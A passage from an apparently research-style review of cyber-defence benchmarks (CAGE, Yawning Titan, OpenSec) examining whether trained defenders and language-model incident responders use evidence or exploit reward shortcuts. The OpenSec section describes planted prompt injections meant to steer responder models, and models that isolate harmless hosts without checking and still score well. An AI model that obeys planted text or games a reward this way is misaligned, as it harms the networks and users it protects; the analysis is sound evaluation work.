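Meander, the other active attacker, has to search for its route. *Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using Causal Modeling and Tree Search* (2024) describes it as exploring one zone at a time and seeking privileged access to every host there before moving on. Its path is harder to predict, but its behaviour is also regular in some ways. According to *Beyond CAGE*, Meander never returns to a host it has successfully exploited, even if the defender has since removed it from that host.

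*Beyond CAGE* also roughly indicates how much better evidence helps against each attacker. One defender trained with no false alarms or missed attacks. Over 100 steps against Meander, it lost 15.18 points, while the team's best competition entry, which had only the ordinary, noisy observations, lost 19.45. Against B-line, it did worse than the entry, losing 14.94 points to the entry's 11.50. Extra information can't lower the best achievable score, so this defender must have learnt less well, perhaps because it used mostly default settings. *Beyond CAGE* attributes the B-line result to the attacker's fixed path, which makes accurate alerts less important.

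Le and Stadler's results show a similar pattern. Their agent estimates the true state by simulating many possible attacks and discarding those that don't match its observations. It beat the competition's top agent by about one point against B-line (−12.82 versus −13.76) and by about five against Meander (−11.56 versus −16.6). But they trained a separate agent for each attacker, while the competition agent had to handle both, so better use of evidence may not explain the whole gain.

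### The foothold that blue cannot remove

Every CAGE 2 attack begins on the same user machine, and blue can't evict red from it. Foley, Hicks and colleagues explain that this rule prevents trivial solutions. They don't say which ones, but the obvious candidate is restoring that machine in the first step, which would end the attack before it spreads.

The rule stops that defence but also gives every episode the same starting point. The defender can assume, without evidence, that red is in the user subnet at step 1 and that the other subnets are still clean. It can also assume that red will start again from the same machine after losing everything else. A trained agent can use these facts to decide where to place decoys and which hosts to restore.

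### A blind defence in Yawning Titan

In a simpler simulator, a fixed entry point can make observations unnecessary altogether. In the line of nodes that Bates and colleagues simulated in Yawning Titan, suppose red moves first and blue restores the entry node at every step, whatever it observes. Each step then goes as follows:

1. The network is clean at the start.
2. Red attacks with probability 0.9. The attack always succeeds, and from a clean network it can only reach the entry node.
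3. Blue restores the entry node, and the network is clean again.

In nine of every ten steps, Red holds one node partway through the step, so the average is 0.9, which is the optimum Bates and colleagues calculated for this order of play. A policy that uses no observations therefore appears to be optimal. This is an inference from their configuration, and they don't describe such a policy.

The paper's results are consistent with this. In the largest network, with 50 nodes, all 25 agents trained on the sparse positive reward reached 0.90. These agents restored a node at every step, but the paper doesn't record which node.

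If blue chooses each action from the observation at the end of the previous step, an agent playing this way always sees a clean network, because each attack begins and ends within a single step. The agent has nothing to react to, so its behaviour can't show whether it would use an observation if one mattered.

Even one scan noticeably worsens blue's result here. If blue scans instead of restoring, red usually keeps the node it has just taken. After that, blue removes one node per step while red usually adds one, so blue catches up only when red stays idle, which takes ten steps on average. One early scan therefore adds about 0.9 × 10 = 9 to an episode total of roughly 90, even if blue restores the right node every time afterwards.

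Restoring only the entry node fails if red can move twice before blue responds. Red takes the entry node with its first move and the next node with its second. When blue restores the entry node, red still holds the second node and can spread from it. Blue can't remove red from the network because it never restores any node except the entry.

In the "random" order of play, only the order in the first step is random. After that the two orders alternate, so red moves twice, then blue moves twice, and so on. Another blind policy can handle this by alternately restoring the entry node and its neighbour. At the worst point of each step, red then holds an average of 1.8 nodes in one step and 0.9 in the next, or 1.35 overall. The table compares three such policies with the best scores that Bates and colleagues report for 10-node networks.

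| Order of play | Blind policy | Calculated score | Best reported score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red first | Restore the entry node | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Blue first, with decoys | Place a decoy on the entry node | 0 | 0 |
| Alternating, without decoys | Restore the entry node and its neighbour in turn | 1.35 | 1.34 |

The second row assumes that a decoy on the entry node always stops red. This assumption fits the agents trained on the sparse positive reward, which placed a decoy in 99 steps out of 100 when blue moved first. The calculated scores don't depend on the size of the network, but the results of training do. With 50 nodes, alternating play and no decoys, those agents left an average of 30.86 nodes compromised, so most of them hadn't found even the blind defence.

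### Defenders tested against the other attacker

A defender that has learnt one attacker's script should do badly against a different one. Three studies trained defenders against either the B-line or the Meander attacker and tested them against both, over 100-step episodes. Scores can be compared only within a study, because the simulators and training settings differ between studies.

| Study | Trained against | Score against B-line | Score against Meander |
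|---|---|---|---|
| Foley, Hicks and colleagues, CAGE 1 | B-line | −10.80 | −61.05 |
| Foley, Hicks and colleagues, CAGE 1 | Meander | −38.52 | −7.06 |
| Foley and colleagues, CAGE 2 | B-line | −12.95 | −269.64 |
| Foley and colleagues, CAGE 2 | Meander | −24.91 | −17.71 |
| McFadden and colleagues, MiniCAGE | B-line | −19.0 | −104.1 |
| McFadden and colleagues, MiniCAGE | Meander | −79.0 | −61.0 |
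| McFadden and colleagues, MiniCAGE | Both | −40.2 | −79.2 |

In all three studies, defenders trained against B-line lost more than five times as many points when they faced Meander instead. Defenders trained against Meander coped better with the switch to B-line, probably because an attacker that searches exposes them to a wider range of situations.

Training against both B-line and Meander helped little in MiniCAGE. When the test attacker could be either, defenders trained against both scored −60.2 and those trained only against B-line scored −61.4, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals. Agents trained against Meander in that study also did poorly, scoring −61.0 even against Meander, so they may have been stuck. McFadden and colleagues ran a separate MiniCAGE experiment on training settings, but it didn't test the agents against an unfamiliar attacker.

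McFadden and colleagues also tested dependence on timing. Defenders trained with blue moving first scored −17.2 in that order and −72.7 when red moved first. Defenders trained with red moving first lost much less when the order was switched, falling from −15.8 to −21.0. The large drop could come from a learnt timetable or from late reactions. If red moves first, it may have gained administrator rights by the time blue's Remove takes effect, and Remove then fails even if blue had good evidence for using it. McFadden and colleagues call blue-first the simulator's original order in this experiment, and Le and Stadler agree, but Bates and colleagues give red-first as the standard.

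*Beyond CAGE* reports two smaller changes that isolate parts of the script. In one, all four user hosts led to both Enterprise0 and Enterprise1, which gave B-line more routes. The best competition entry's score against B-line fell from −11.5 to −19.4, while its score against Meander barely changed. Two of the team's other five entries were hardly affected, so not every trained defender depended on the original routes.

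The other change created RandomMeander, which may attack a host again after exploiting it. This attacker is less efficient because it wastes moves on hosts it already holds. A simple defender that responds to alerts with Restore did better against it than against Meander (−175.22 compared with −192.62). Five of the six trained defenders did worse, probably because they had learnt that Meander doesn't return to hosts it has exploited. The score of one of these five fell from −22.82 to −37.54.

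These tests show that the defenders depended on the attacker they trained against, but not that they ignored evidence. An agent can read every alert correctly and still fail if it has only learnt to respond to situations that B-line creates. The studies also report scores but not how often the agents used Analyse in each test, so it is unclear whether the agents investigated less against a predictable attacker.

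### Identifying the attacker, then switching policy

One response to poor transfer is to train a specialist for each attacker and add a controller that chooses between them. Foley, Hicks and colleagues won the first CAGE challenge with an agent of this kind, whose controller could switch specialists at every step. The agent scored −11.01 against B-line and −5.84 against Meander, while choosing a specialist at random gave −41.68 and −33.52.

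In CAGE 2, Foley and colleagues had the controller decide only once, at the fourth step. One version uses a fixed rule that identifies the attacker as Meander if red has scanned two different hosts by then, and otherwise as B-line or no attacker. A second version learns which observation sequences go with each attacker. Both chose correctly in all 1,000 test episodes.

The controllers use evidence, but they need very little. They only have to tell a few known attackers apart, and the scan flags they rely on arrive without any investigation action. After the fourth step, the specialist takes over and can follow the timetable it learnt in training. The fixed rule would also classify an attacker with a new strategy as one of the known types.

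The specialists did, however, rely on their observations. When Foley and colleagues hid the information about red's access to each host from the trained Meander specialist, its average score fell to −781.23, close to the −972 that a defender scores by doing nothing. B-line specialists also lost heavily without some of their inputs. Hiding even the single value that shows whether the last action succeeded made their losses two to three times as large.

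This is good evidence that the agents used their observations, but it doesn't show that they needed them. An agent trained with an input may fail when that input is removed, even if another agent trained without it could have learnt to rely on the step count. In CAGE 2, the access information also reflects the defender's earlier actions, so hiding it removes part of the agent's memory as well as its evidence.

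None of these studies reports a trained defender that stopped investigating because the attack proceeded in stages. The Yawning Titan agents that restored at every step and never scanned are the closest example. But their observations already listed the compromised nodes, and Bates and colleagues don't attribute the behaviour to the attack's structure.

### Bonuses tied to a stage

Rewards can add to the problem if they are larger for stopping an attack at a later stage. Suppose, with invented values, that a defender earns 1 point for stopping red after an exploit and 2 points for stopping it after it gains administrator rights. If a defender that waits still stops red nine times out of ten, it earns 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 points on average. Letting the attack continue therefore earns more than stopping it early, unless the reward deducts more than 0.8 for the harm done in the meantime.

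An agent can wait in this way without gathering evidence. If the observation includes a label for the current stage, the agent can learn to contain as soon as the label changes. Such a label would have to come from the simulator's true state, which is not available to any real monitoring tool. Without a label, if the attack follows a fixed timetable, the agent can use the step count to predict when the higher-reward stage begins.

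The standard CAGE 2 reward has no bonuses, but its penalties grow as red advances. Restoring a user host loses the agent 1 point and saves 0.1 per step, so it takes ten steps to make up the loss, ignoring what red might do next from that host. Restoring a server saves a full point per step, so it takes only one step. Bates and colleagues argue that this biases agents towards restoring servers, even though red has to pass through the user hosts to reach them.

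The MiniCAGE agents that Bates and colleagues trained on the standard reward used about 57 of their 86 restorations per episode on enterprise servers and 16 on user hosts. Agents trained on the sparse positive reward, which is given only while red stays in the user subnet, used 63 of their 66 restorations on user hosts. Bates and colleagues suggest that, under the standard reward, the best way to protect the operational server may be to sacrifice enterprise hosts and keep red stuck there, which they consider untenable on a real network. The counts show where each reward led agents to act, but not whether the agents had evidence of a compromise when they acted.

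## Language-model responders that contain before they check

The action counts from MiniCAGE don't show whether a defender had evidence of a compromise when it acted. This is easier to establish in OpenSec, the incident-response simulator for language models, because a model has to request each piece of evidence. The record of an episode therefore shows what the model had read before each containment action. Barnes used such records to measure how often four language models checked a target before containing it.

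### An incident the model has to look up

Each episode starts from a seed, a file that sets out what really happened in one incident and when each piece of evidence appears. By default, the model then has up to 15 steps to investigate, contain targets and submit a report.

A second language model plays the attacker. The attack starts with a phishing email, after which the attacker uses stolen credentials, moves to another machine, reaches the data and tries to steal it. The simulator allows only moves that fit the current stage, though the attacker can sometimes choose between branches. The attack continues until the defender contains it. The simulator can store the attacker's moves and replay them, so a defender that repeats its actions faces the same attack. The simulation uses no real malware, and the scenarios cover only this common type of intrusion.

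Each piece of evidence has a recorded source and a trust level. Every scenario also contains a prompt injection, which is text the attacker plants to steer any language model that reads it. A planted email might urge the responder to isolate a harmless server. Analysts have to open phishing emails to investigate them, so the responder can't simply refuse to read such material.

During development, Barnes noticed that models were less likely to contain anything when the evidence lacked realistic sources and trust labels. The labels may therefore make models more likely to act, but Barnes gives no figures for this effect.

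Every episode contains an attack, so a model that assumes one is under way is always right about that and only has to pick the right targets. The same assumption would lead to more mistakes in a real security team, where many alerts are false alarms.

### What the reward pays for a check

The reward for an episode is the sum of four components:

| Component | Points |
|---|---|
| Attribution | +1 for each detail of the attack identified correctly, −0.5 for each left unknown |
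| Containment | +1 for each correct action, −0.5 for each mistaken one, up to a cap |
| Injection safety | −2 for each violation after reading planted text |
| Efficiency | −0.1 for each step |

According to the project's leaderboard, OpenSec (2026), penalties are capped at 1 point for each type of action. An agent that makes a third mistaken isolation therefore loses only the step charge, which is the problem with capped penalties described earlier. It loses nothing for failing to contain a real target. Barnes deliberately left out a penalty for this, as something to add once models choose their targets correctly.

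Barnes argues that the reward discourages indiscriminate containment because a mistaken action is worse than no action. But a correct action earns twice what a mistaken one loses. If a target is compromised with probability p, containing it without a check earns, on average:

p − 0.5(1 − p) − 0.1

This is positive whenever p is above 0.4, so a model can gain by containing a target that is more likely to be clean than compromised.

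Checking first often earns even more. Assume that a check takes one step and settles the question. The model then pays 0.1 for the check, and contains the target only if it is compromised, which earns 1 minus another 0.1 for the step. On average that comes to:

0.9p − 0.1

Checking first earns the most reward when p is between about 0.11 and 0.83. Ignoring the target is better below that range, and acting at once is better above it. At p = 0.6, for example, checking first earns 0.44 and acting at once earns 0.30. The attacker's progress doesn't reduce the reward, so a delay adds only the step penalty. Until the cap takes effect, a model that maximised this reward would check most doubtful targets.

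The injection penalty could discourage checking. Barnes counts a violation when a model has read a planted message and then makes a tool call containing text from it, such as a domain name that appeared nowhere else. As worded, the rule covers log queries as well as containment actions. A model that sensibly searched the logs for a suspicious domain from a planted email would lose 2 points, 20 times the penalty for a step. The reported violation rates don't distinguish such queries from cases where the planted text led a model to contain the wrong target.

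### The measures on a short trace

OpenSec computes two measures from the order of actions in an episode. Time to first containment is the step at which the model first contains anything. The evidence-gated action rate is the share of containment actions taken after the model had fetched trusted evidence about the target.

The containment rate is the share of episodes with at least one containment action, and the false-positive rate is the share with at least one mistaken containment.

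In this invented episode, host A is clean and hosts B and C are compromised. The last column includes the step penalty but not attribution.

| Step | Action | Trusted evidence about the target beforehand | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read an untrusted alert that names A | – | −0.1 |
| 2 | Isolate A | No | −0.6 |
| 3 | Read trusted logs on B | – | −0.1 |
| 4 | Isolate B | Yes | +0.9 |
| 5 | Isolate C | No | +0.9 |

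The time to first containment is step 2. Only one of the three isolations followed trusted evidence about its target, so the evidence-gated action rate is 1/3. The alert about A doesn't count because it is untrusted, and the logs on B contain nothing about C. The episode also counts towards the false-positive rate because A was clean.

The model had no evidence against C, but isolating C earned as much as isolating B, and skipping the check saved a step. The reward has no term for whether the model had evidence when it acted.

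If the model had first read five emails unrelated to A, B or C, its time to first containment would have risen from 2 to 7, but its evidence-gated rate would still have been 1/3.

If the model had instead read trusted logs on A before isolating it, the first containment would come at step 3 and the evidence-gated rate would be 2/3. The rate would still be 2/3 if the logs showed that A was clean and the model isolated it anyway, because the measure records whether a model fetched evidence but not whether the evidence supported the action.

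### Four models over 40 episodes

Barnes ran GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic), Gemini 3 Flash (Google) and DeepSeek v3.2 (DeepSeek, a Chinese company) through 40 episodes each. The fourth column of the table is calculated from the second and third, and covers only episodes in which the model contained something.

| Model | Containment rate | False-positive rate | Share of episodes with containment that included a mistake | Average step of first containment | Evidence-gated action rate |
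|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 4.1 | 0.375 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65.0% | 70% | 9.0 | 0.542 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 57.5% | 77% | 8.6 | 0.429 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45.0% | 72% | 10.6 | 0.392 |

GPT-5.2 earned a higher average reward than Sonnet 4.5 (3.07 versus 2.37), although it made a mistaken containment in 33 episodes and Sonnet in only 18. This is possible because one correct and one mistaken containment together add 0.5 points before step penalties, while containing nothing adds none. Sonnet contained nothing in 15 episodes, and the reward included no penalty for leaving the attacker free to continue.

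Finishing sooner probably also helped GPT-5.2. In an earlier version of the paper, which has the same 0.70-point gap between the two models, GPT-5.2 submitted its report about 2.6 steps sooner than Sonnet. At 0.1 points per step, that accounts for roughly 0.26 points of the gap.

A false-positive rate of 82.5% means that 82.5% of episodes included at least one mistaken containment, so the share of containment actions that were wrong could be much lower. In the earlier version of the paper, GPT-5.2 averaged 1.23 mistaken containments per episode, with a maximum of three.

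Barnes says three of the models in that version triggered nearly every containment action available. The counts seem too low for that, unless the scenarios offer very few targets. With counts this low, the cap on penalties probably made little difference to these scores, because it takes effect only at the third mistake of the same type.

### Waiting longer is not the same as checking the target

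Sonnet 4.5 waited more than six steps longer than GPT-5.2 before its first containment, but its evidence-gated action rate was almost the same, at 0.392 against 0.375. On these figures, Sonnet was hardly more likely to have read trusted evidence about a particular target before containing it, so a late first containment is poor evidence that a model checked its targets.

Sonnet's false-positive rate was lower than GPT-5.2's mostly because it contained nothing in 15 of its 40 episodes. Of the 25 episodes in which it contained something, 18 (72%) included a mistake. If it had made mistakes in those 25 as often as GPT-5.2 did, its overall false-positive rate would have been about 52%, so the 15 episodes without containment account for about 31 of the 37.5 percentage points between the two models. The rest could be chance, since the 95% confidence intervals for Sonnet's 72% (52% to 86%) and GPT-5.2's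 82.5% (68% to 91%) overlap.

The two evidence-gated rates, 0.392 for Sonnet and 0.375 for GPT-5.2, may be close only because of how the evaluation averages them. The rate covers only containment actions, so episodes without any should be excluded. If the evaluation instead scores those episodes as zero and averages over all 40, Sonnet's rate in the episodes where it acted would be 0.392 / 0.625, or about 0.63, while GPT-5.2's would stay at 0.375 because it acted in every episode. Sonnet's longer wait would then have come with more checking. The published averages don't indicate which method Barnes used. Either way, the invented trace shows that a model can wait longer without checking its targets.

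### Two sets of figures

The results above come from the latest version of the paper. An earlier version (v2, 30 January 2026) gives different figures for the same four models and lists them under slightly different names.

| Model | Containment rate, v2 | Containment rate, latest | False-positive rate, v2 | False-positive rate, latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 82.5% |
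| DeepSeek v3.2 | 100% | 92.5% | 90% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 75.0% | 97% | 57.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85% | 62.5% | 72% | 45.0% |

The OpenSec leaderboard helps to establish the order of the paper's versions. One edition, dated 9 February 2026, takes its figures for these four models from the paper and gives 45% as the lowest false-positive rate, which matches only the version with the lower figures.

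In v2, three of the four models contained something in every episode, and Barnes presented Sonnet as the exception. In the latest version, only GPT-5.2 contained something in every episode, while the other three did so in 62.5% to 92.5% of episodes. GPT-5.2 also acts earlier in the latest version, at step 4.1 on average instead of 6.95.

Barnes changed the evaluation set between versions, from 40 seeds at standard difficulty to 60 seeds across three difficulty levels, which may explain part of the difference. The latest version lists only 20 standard seeds but reports 40 standard episodes per model. If each seed ran twice, the 40 episodes contain less independent information than the confidence intervals above assume.

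### The reward did not cause this behaviour

Barnes didn't train any of these four models on OpenSec's reward. Each model received a prompt, acted, and then got a score, so the reward can't have caused its behaviour. Their behaviour fits the description of an investigation shortcut in that they often acted without trusted evidence and still earned substantial rewards, but they must have acquired the habit elsewhere.

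The results show a weakness in using the reward to choose between models. A developer who selected the model with the highest average reward would pick GPT-5.2 over Sonnet 4.5, even though GPT-5.2 disrupted something harmless in nearly twice as many episodes. Whether training on this reward would teach a model to skip checks is a separate question.

Barnes suggests that differences in how companies train their models may explain why some show more restraint, but the experiment doesn't test this. The prompt may also have encouraged the models to use containment tools, because it listed every one and gave examples of how to call it. The evaluation settings that OpenSec lists limited each response to 600 tokens and included no request for extended reasoning. Sonnet 4.5 used no reasoning tokens. A model with more tokens for reasoning might check more often, but these results don't include that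 comparison.

### Training a small model on the reward

Barnes also trained one model, Qwen3-4B, using the four reward components above and GDPO, a variant of the GRPO algorithm. Qwen3-4B has about 4 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading models.

GRPO adds up the reward components before it compares a model's attempts at the same task, so two attempts with equal totals get the same advantage, even if one contained the right host and the other only identified more details of the attack. GDPO avoids this by comparing attempts on each component separately and then adding the results.

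Dividing each reward component by its own standard deviation gives the small step penalty about as much influence as the containment score, unless the developer adjusts the weights. Training could then discourage extra investigative queries more strongly than one would expect from the penalty's nominal 0.1 points. Barnes didn't test for this effect.

The trained model contained something in 75% of episodes and made at least one mistake in 70%, so nearly every episode with a containment also included a mistake. It contained 47.5% of the true targets and submitted a report in only 25% of episodes. Barnes concludes that reinforcement learning on this reward alone is insufficient and proposes first training the model on examples of successful episodes.

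These figures don't show what the training changed, because Barnes compares the trained model with Sonnet 4.5, not with Qwen3-4B before training. The paper's conclusion also reversed between versions. In v2, where Sonnet's containment rate is 85%, Barnes writes that the trained model learnt to act less often. In the latest version, where Sonnet's rate is 62.5%, Barnes describes the trained model as acting more often than Sonnet.

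*OpenSec GDPO 4B* (2026), a summary of the published model by the hosting company Featherless AI, compares Qwen3-4B before and after training. The model already took at least one containment action in 97.5% of episodes before training, and it did so in all of them afterwards. Its average reward rose 19%, from 2.720 to 3.238. The false-positive rate also rose, while the evidence-gated action rate showed only a modest improvement that was not statistically significant.

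The summary also reports that blast radius fell from 0.525 to 0.483. In v2 of the paper, this term means the average number of mistaken containments per episode, but later OpenSec results use it for the ratio of mistaken to correct containments. If the summary uses the later meaning, the model made fewer mistaken containments for each correct one but made them in more episodes.

Featherless AI's summary probably describes a different training run from the one in the paper. The two differ in containment rate (100% against 75%) and in the processors used for training. The summary also lists two reward components, gating and reporting, that aren't among the paper's four, and it leaves out injection safety. Gating presumably rewards a model for fetching evidence before it acts, but the summary doesn't define it.

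If the summary is accurate, training raised the reward by nearly a fifth, but the model checked hardly more than before and made a mistake in more episodes. This is the closest OpenSec comes to showing that a model can improve its score without learning to investigate. The untrained model already took a containment action in almost every episode, so the result doesn't show that training created the habit of containing before checking.

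It is also unclear whether skipping the check was the best policy, since the evidence is a single run of a small model, with some uncertainty about which reward it used. Under the reward in the paper, checking a doubtful target usually earns more than acting at once, so the model may have been stuck with a worse policy.

### Results on newer models

The leaderboard has since grown to eight models. Three of them are easier to compare because they contained something in every episode, so the uncertainty about how to average the evidence-gated rate doesn't affect them.

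| Model | Evidence-gated action rate | False-positive rate | Average step of first containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.375 | 82.5% | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.626 | 97.5% | 7.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.722 | 92.5% | 9.8 |

The two newer models waited longer than GPT-5.2 and checked their targets much more often, yet they made a mistake in more episodes. One possible reason is that they took more containment actions per episode, which would give them more chances to err. Another is that they fetched the evidence but misread it. The evidence-gated rate would still credit those actions, because it accepts any trusted evidence about the target.

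On OpenSec's leaderboard, GPT-5.2 Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 for programming, acts at step 4.3, almost as early as GPT-5.2. Its evidence-gated rate is slightly lower than GPT-5.2's, at 0.352, but its false-positive rate is only 60%. Across these models, neither waiting longer nor fetching evidence is reliably associated with fewer mistaken containments.

A literature search found no independent replication of these results and no OpenSec scores for models released after February 2026, even though the seeds, the scoring code and the baseline traces are public.

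## Finding the shortcut in the action records of trained network defenders

Unlike the language models in OpenSec, defenders trained by reinforcement learning in CAGE 2, CAGE 4 or Yawning Titan receive much of their evidence without asking for it. One agent may contain hosts on good evidence without ever using Analyse, while another may use Analyse constantly and ignore the results. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a fuller record than these simulators normally save, and must then change the evidence to see whether the agent's actions change too.

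### From a raw record to the evidence behind each action

The procedure has four steps:

1. At every time step, record the observation, the action the agent requested, the action the simulator executed, the reward and the true state.
2. Count the executed actions by type.
3. For each containment, find what evidence the agent already had about that host.
4. Change the evidence and check whether the agent acts differently.

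Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, audited the CAGE 4 simulator and the two defenders that other researchers most often compare against. The challenge's own script saves observations, executed actions and a total reward for each episode. It leaves out requested actions, the reward at each step and the true state. Its output therefore isn't enough to judge whether a particular containment was right, so Rice and colleagues wrote their own recorder.

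Rice and colleagues at first saved the true state after each step had run. Because a successful Restore leaves the host clean, every successful Restore looked like a mistake, and the measured share of correct ones was a fraction of a percent. Saving the state before the action takes effect avoids this.

Counting an agent's actions shows how often it investigated, which its score can't show. Rice and colleagues ran three passive defenders in CAGE 4: one used Monitor at every step, one alternated Analyse with Sleep, and one only slept. All three scored −6,592.68. Investigating affects the score only through the containment that follows it. But a low count doesn't prove that an agent lacked evidence. For example, the Yawning Titan agents that never scanned had a list of compromised nodes in every observation.

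The third step is similar to OpenSec's evidence-gated action rate, but it also has to count alerts that arrive without a request as evidence. Otherwise an agent that responds to a clear alarm looks as if it acted blindly. An alert should stop counting once the agent has cleaned the host, because the agent has already dealt with that intrusion. When an action takes several steps, only evidence the agent had when it chose the action should count. A CAGE 4 Restore completes four steps after the agent chooses it, so alerts in that interval can't have influenced the choice.

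Even a perfect link between alerts and containments doesn't prove that the agent is responding to the alerts. If the attack follows a fixed timetable, an agent that acts only on the step count will often contain a host just after an alert about it. The fourth step addresses this.

### Three ways to change the evidence

To test whether an agent uses its analysis results, the researcher replaces each one with a result drawn at random, regardless of whether the host is compromised. The agent can still use Analyse, with the same delay as before. If it contains hosts equally often after "clean" and "compromised" results, it isn't using the results. It may still be using free alerts, which this test doesn't change.

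**Shuffled observations.** At each step, the agent receives the observation from the same step of a different episode. The observation is realistic and typical for that step, but it contains no information about the current attack. An agent that follows a timetable will keep its score, while one that depends on current evidence will do much worse. If all episodes look alike, however, shuffling changes very little, and even an agent that uses its observations will appear to ignore them. If the observation includes the agent's own past actions, as in CAGE 2, shuffling also destroys its memory, so the researcher should leave that part intact.

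As a baseline, the researcher trains a blind policy, a new agent that receives only the step count. If it scores as well as the agent with full observations, an agent can reach that score without observing the network, as the fixed restore pattern showed in Yawning Titan. This tests the simulator, so it can't establish whether a particular agent uses its observations. A low score doesn't prove that observations are needed, since training may have missed a good blind policy, as it apparently did on the 50-node networks without decoys.

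| Test | If the score holds up | If the score falls |
|---|---|---|
| Uninformative analysis results, trained agent | The agent doesn't depend on what Analyse returns | The agent depends on those results |
| Shuffled observations, trained agent | The agent follows a timetable, or the episodes are too alike | The agent depends on evidence from the present episode |
| Blind policy, trained from scratch | The simulator doesn't require evidence for this score | Evidence helps, or training missed a good blind policy |

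The first two tests show which information a trained agent relies on. To find out whether the agent needed that information, the researcher has to train another agent without it.

A cheaper check compares the policy's probabilities directly. Take a recorded observation o in which host A has an exploit flag, make a copy o′ with only that flag cleared, and calculate:

Δ = π(contain A | o) − π(contain A | o′)

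If the agent restores A with probability 0.70 when the flag is present and 0.68 when it is absent, the flag has almost no effect on that decision. A difference near zero across many recorded situations suggests that the agent ignores the flag. If the agent has internal memory, the researcher has to replay the episode up to that point, because the agent may have stored the same information earlier.

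Blind baselines have exposed weak benchmarks outside cyber defence. *SMACv2* (2022) examines SMAC, a benchmark in which teams of agents fight battles in the video game StarCraft II. It compares agents that received the usual observations with agents that received only their own identity and the time step. The blind agents did significantly worse overall, but there were only four maps on which they couldn't learn a good policy at all. *SMACv2* attributes this to a lack of randomness, because if every battle unfolds nearly the same way, an agent only needs to learn one sequence of good moves.

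### Evidence tests on cyber defenders

The feature-ablation study by Foley and colleagues comes closest to the shuffling test. They wanted to know whether their CAGE 2 agents were defending the network or had found an unintended way to score. They hid one kind of input at a time from three trained specialists, one for Meander and two for B-line: red's apparent access to each host, red's scans, or whether the agent's last action had succeeded.

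The Meander specialist, which collapsed without the access information, still scored −44.70 without the scan information. One B-line specialist depended mainly on access, and hiding scans usually did little harm, while the other depended heavily on both, especially scans. With all their inputs, the two scored similarly against B-line (−14.43 and −12.95), so it was impossible to tell from those scores which evidence each agent was using.

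Foley and colleagues checked the result with SHAP, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to a model's output. Access contributed most and scans second most for all three specialists. The researchers conclude that the agents recognise the need to remove attackers from hosts.

The results are strong evidence against a purely blind policy, but they can't establish whether these agents investigated. According to *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence*, the simulator marks a host as compromised at user level after an exploit flag, and at administrator level after it detects malicious files. Hiding the access information therefore removes automatic alerts, any findings from Analyse, and the agent's memory of its own actions all at once. To isolate the effect of investigation, a researcher would have to falsify only the information that Analyse adds.

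Other studies have changed the quality of the evidence agents receive during training. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Network Defense* (2024) introduced H-MARL, a CAGE 4 defender, and tested additions to its observations. Adding a history of suspicious events raised the reward by 12% compared with the basic observations alone. Past alerts therefore had some value in CAGE 4, although the agents with only basic observations may have learnt less well.

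*Training Automated Defense Strategies Using Graph-based Cyber Attack Simulations* (2023) describes an experiment with 15 combinations of false-alert and missed-alert rates. It trains and evaluates a separate defender for each combination and compares it with a simple tripwire rule and a random policy. An alert carries no information when it is equally likely on clean and compromised parts of the network, which happens when:

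false-alert rate = 1 − missed-alert rate

The experiment's range of rates includes a false-alert rate of 100% with no missed alerts, which means every sensor fires all the time. An agent trained on these alerts is almost a blind baseline, and the gap between its reward and that of an agent with perfect alerts would measure how much accurate alerts improve reward.

An attacker can also change the evidence. *Network Defense is Not a Game* (2021) describes an earlier experiment on a 10-node network in which a defender could isolate a host or move it to another network. The reward penalised unnecessary isolations and moves. When the attacker added actions that looked like ordinary use, the trained defender did significantly worse. A policy that ignored its observations couldn't have been misled this way, so the defender was probably using the evidence and misreading it. But the extra actions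 may also have disrupted a schedule of actions it had learnt, and the score alone isn't enough to separate the two effects.

*The MAL Simulator* reports a similar drop against an unfamiliar attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The defender trained with false and missed alerts still did best on average. The attacker may have chosen a route with fewer observable steps, which would hurt any defender that relied on alerts. But that route was also quicker, so defenders had less time to respond.

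A literature search found no study that shuffled a network defender's observations between episodes, falsified only the results of Analyse, or trained a defender's policy on the step count alone.

### Two CAGE 2 entrants, action by action

An agent's actions can be compared with the true state without any of these tests. *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms* (Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) did this for two entrants in CAGE 2, Cardiff University's agent, which came first, and Mindrake's, which came third.

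The researchers ran each agent for 1,000 episodes in each of nine configurations, which combined three attackers (B-line, Meander and Sleep) with three episode lengths (30, 50 and 100 steps). Before every blue action, they saved the true state of the 12 hosts that red could attack. They could tell which agent had caused each change when blue and red acted on different hosts in the same step. They couldn't reproduce the official competition scores exactly, but their results followed the same general pattern.

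The two agents relied on different actions. Mindrake mostly placed decoys, while Cardiff mostly used Analyse and Remove. Neither chose its containment actions efficiently:

| Measure | Cardiff | Mindrake |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Restores on hosts where red had only user-level access | about 65–70% | about 65–70% |
| Removes on such hosts, as a share of all actions | 0.26% | 0.12% |

In the first row, Remove would have cleared the host just as well, without the one-point penalty. The second row excludes episodes with the Sleep attacker. In the remaining episodes, about 56% of Cardiff's actions were Removes, but only roughly one Remove in 200 (0.26 / 56) targeted a host where it could work. In a 100-step episode, Cardiff would use Remove about 56 times, and about three episodes in four would include no useful Remove.

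These figures show that the agents targeted their actions poorly, but the agents may still have had evidence when they acted. The study compares each action with the true state, which the agents couldn't see, so a Remove that follows a false alarm and a Remove chosen at random both count as ineffective. To show that the agents skipped investigation, it would also have to compare each action with what the agent had observed.

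Since Remove carries no penalty, an agent also has no reason to save it for real intrusions. Claypoole and colleagues noticed that, in individual episodes, each agent tended to repeat one action when it wasn't responding to an exploit. For Cardiff, that action was Remove. Filling spare steps this way seems harmless in the simulator, but killing processes on clean machines could disrupt real users. Cardiff also used Analyse often, so its many wasted Removes don't mean that it generally skipped investigation.

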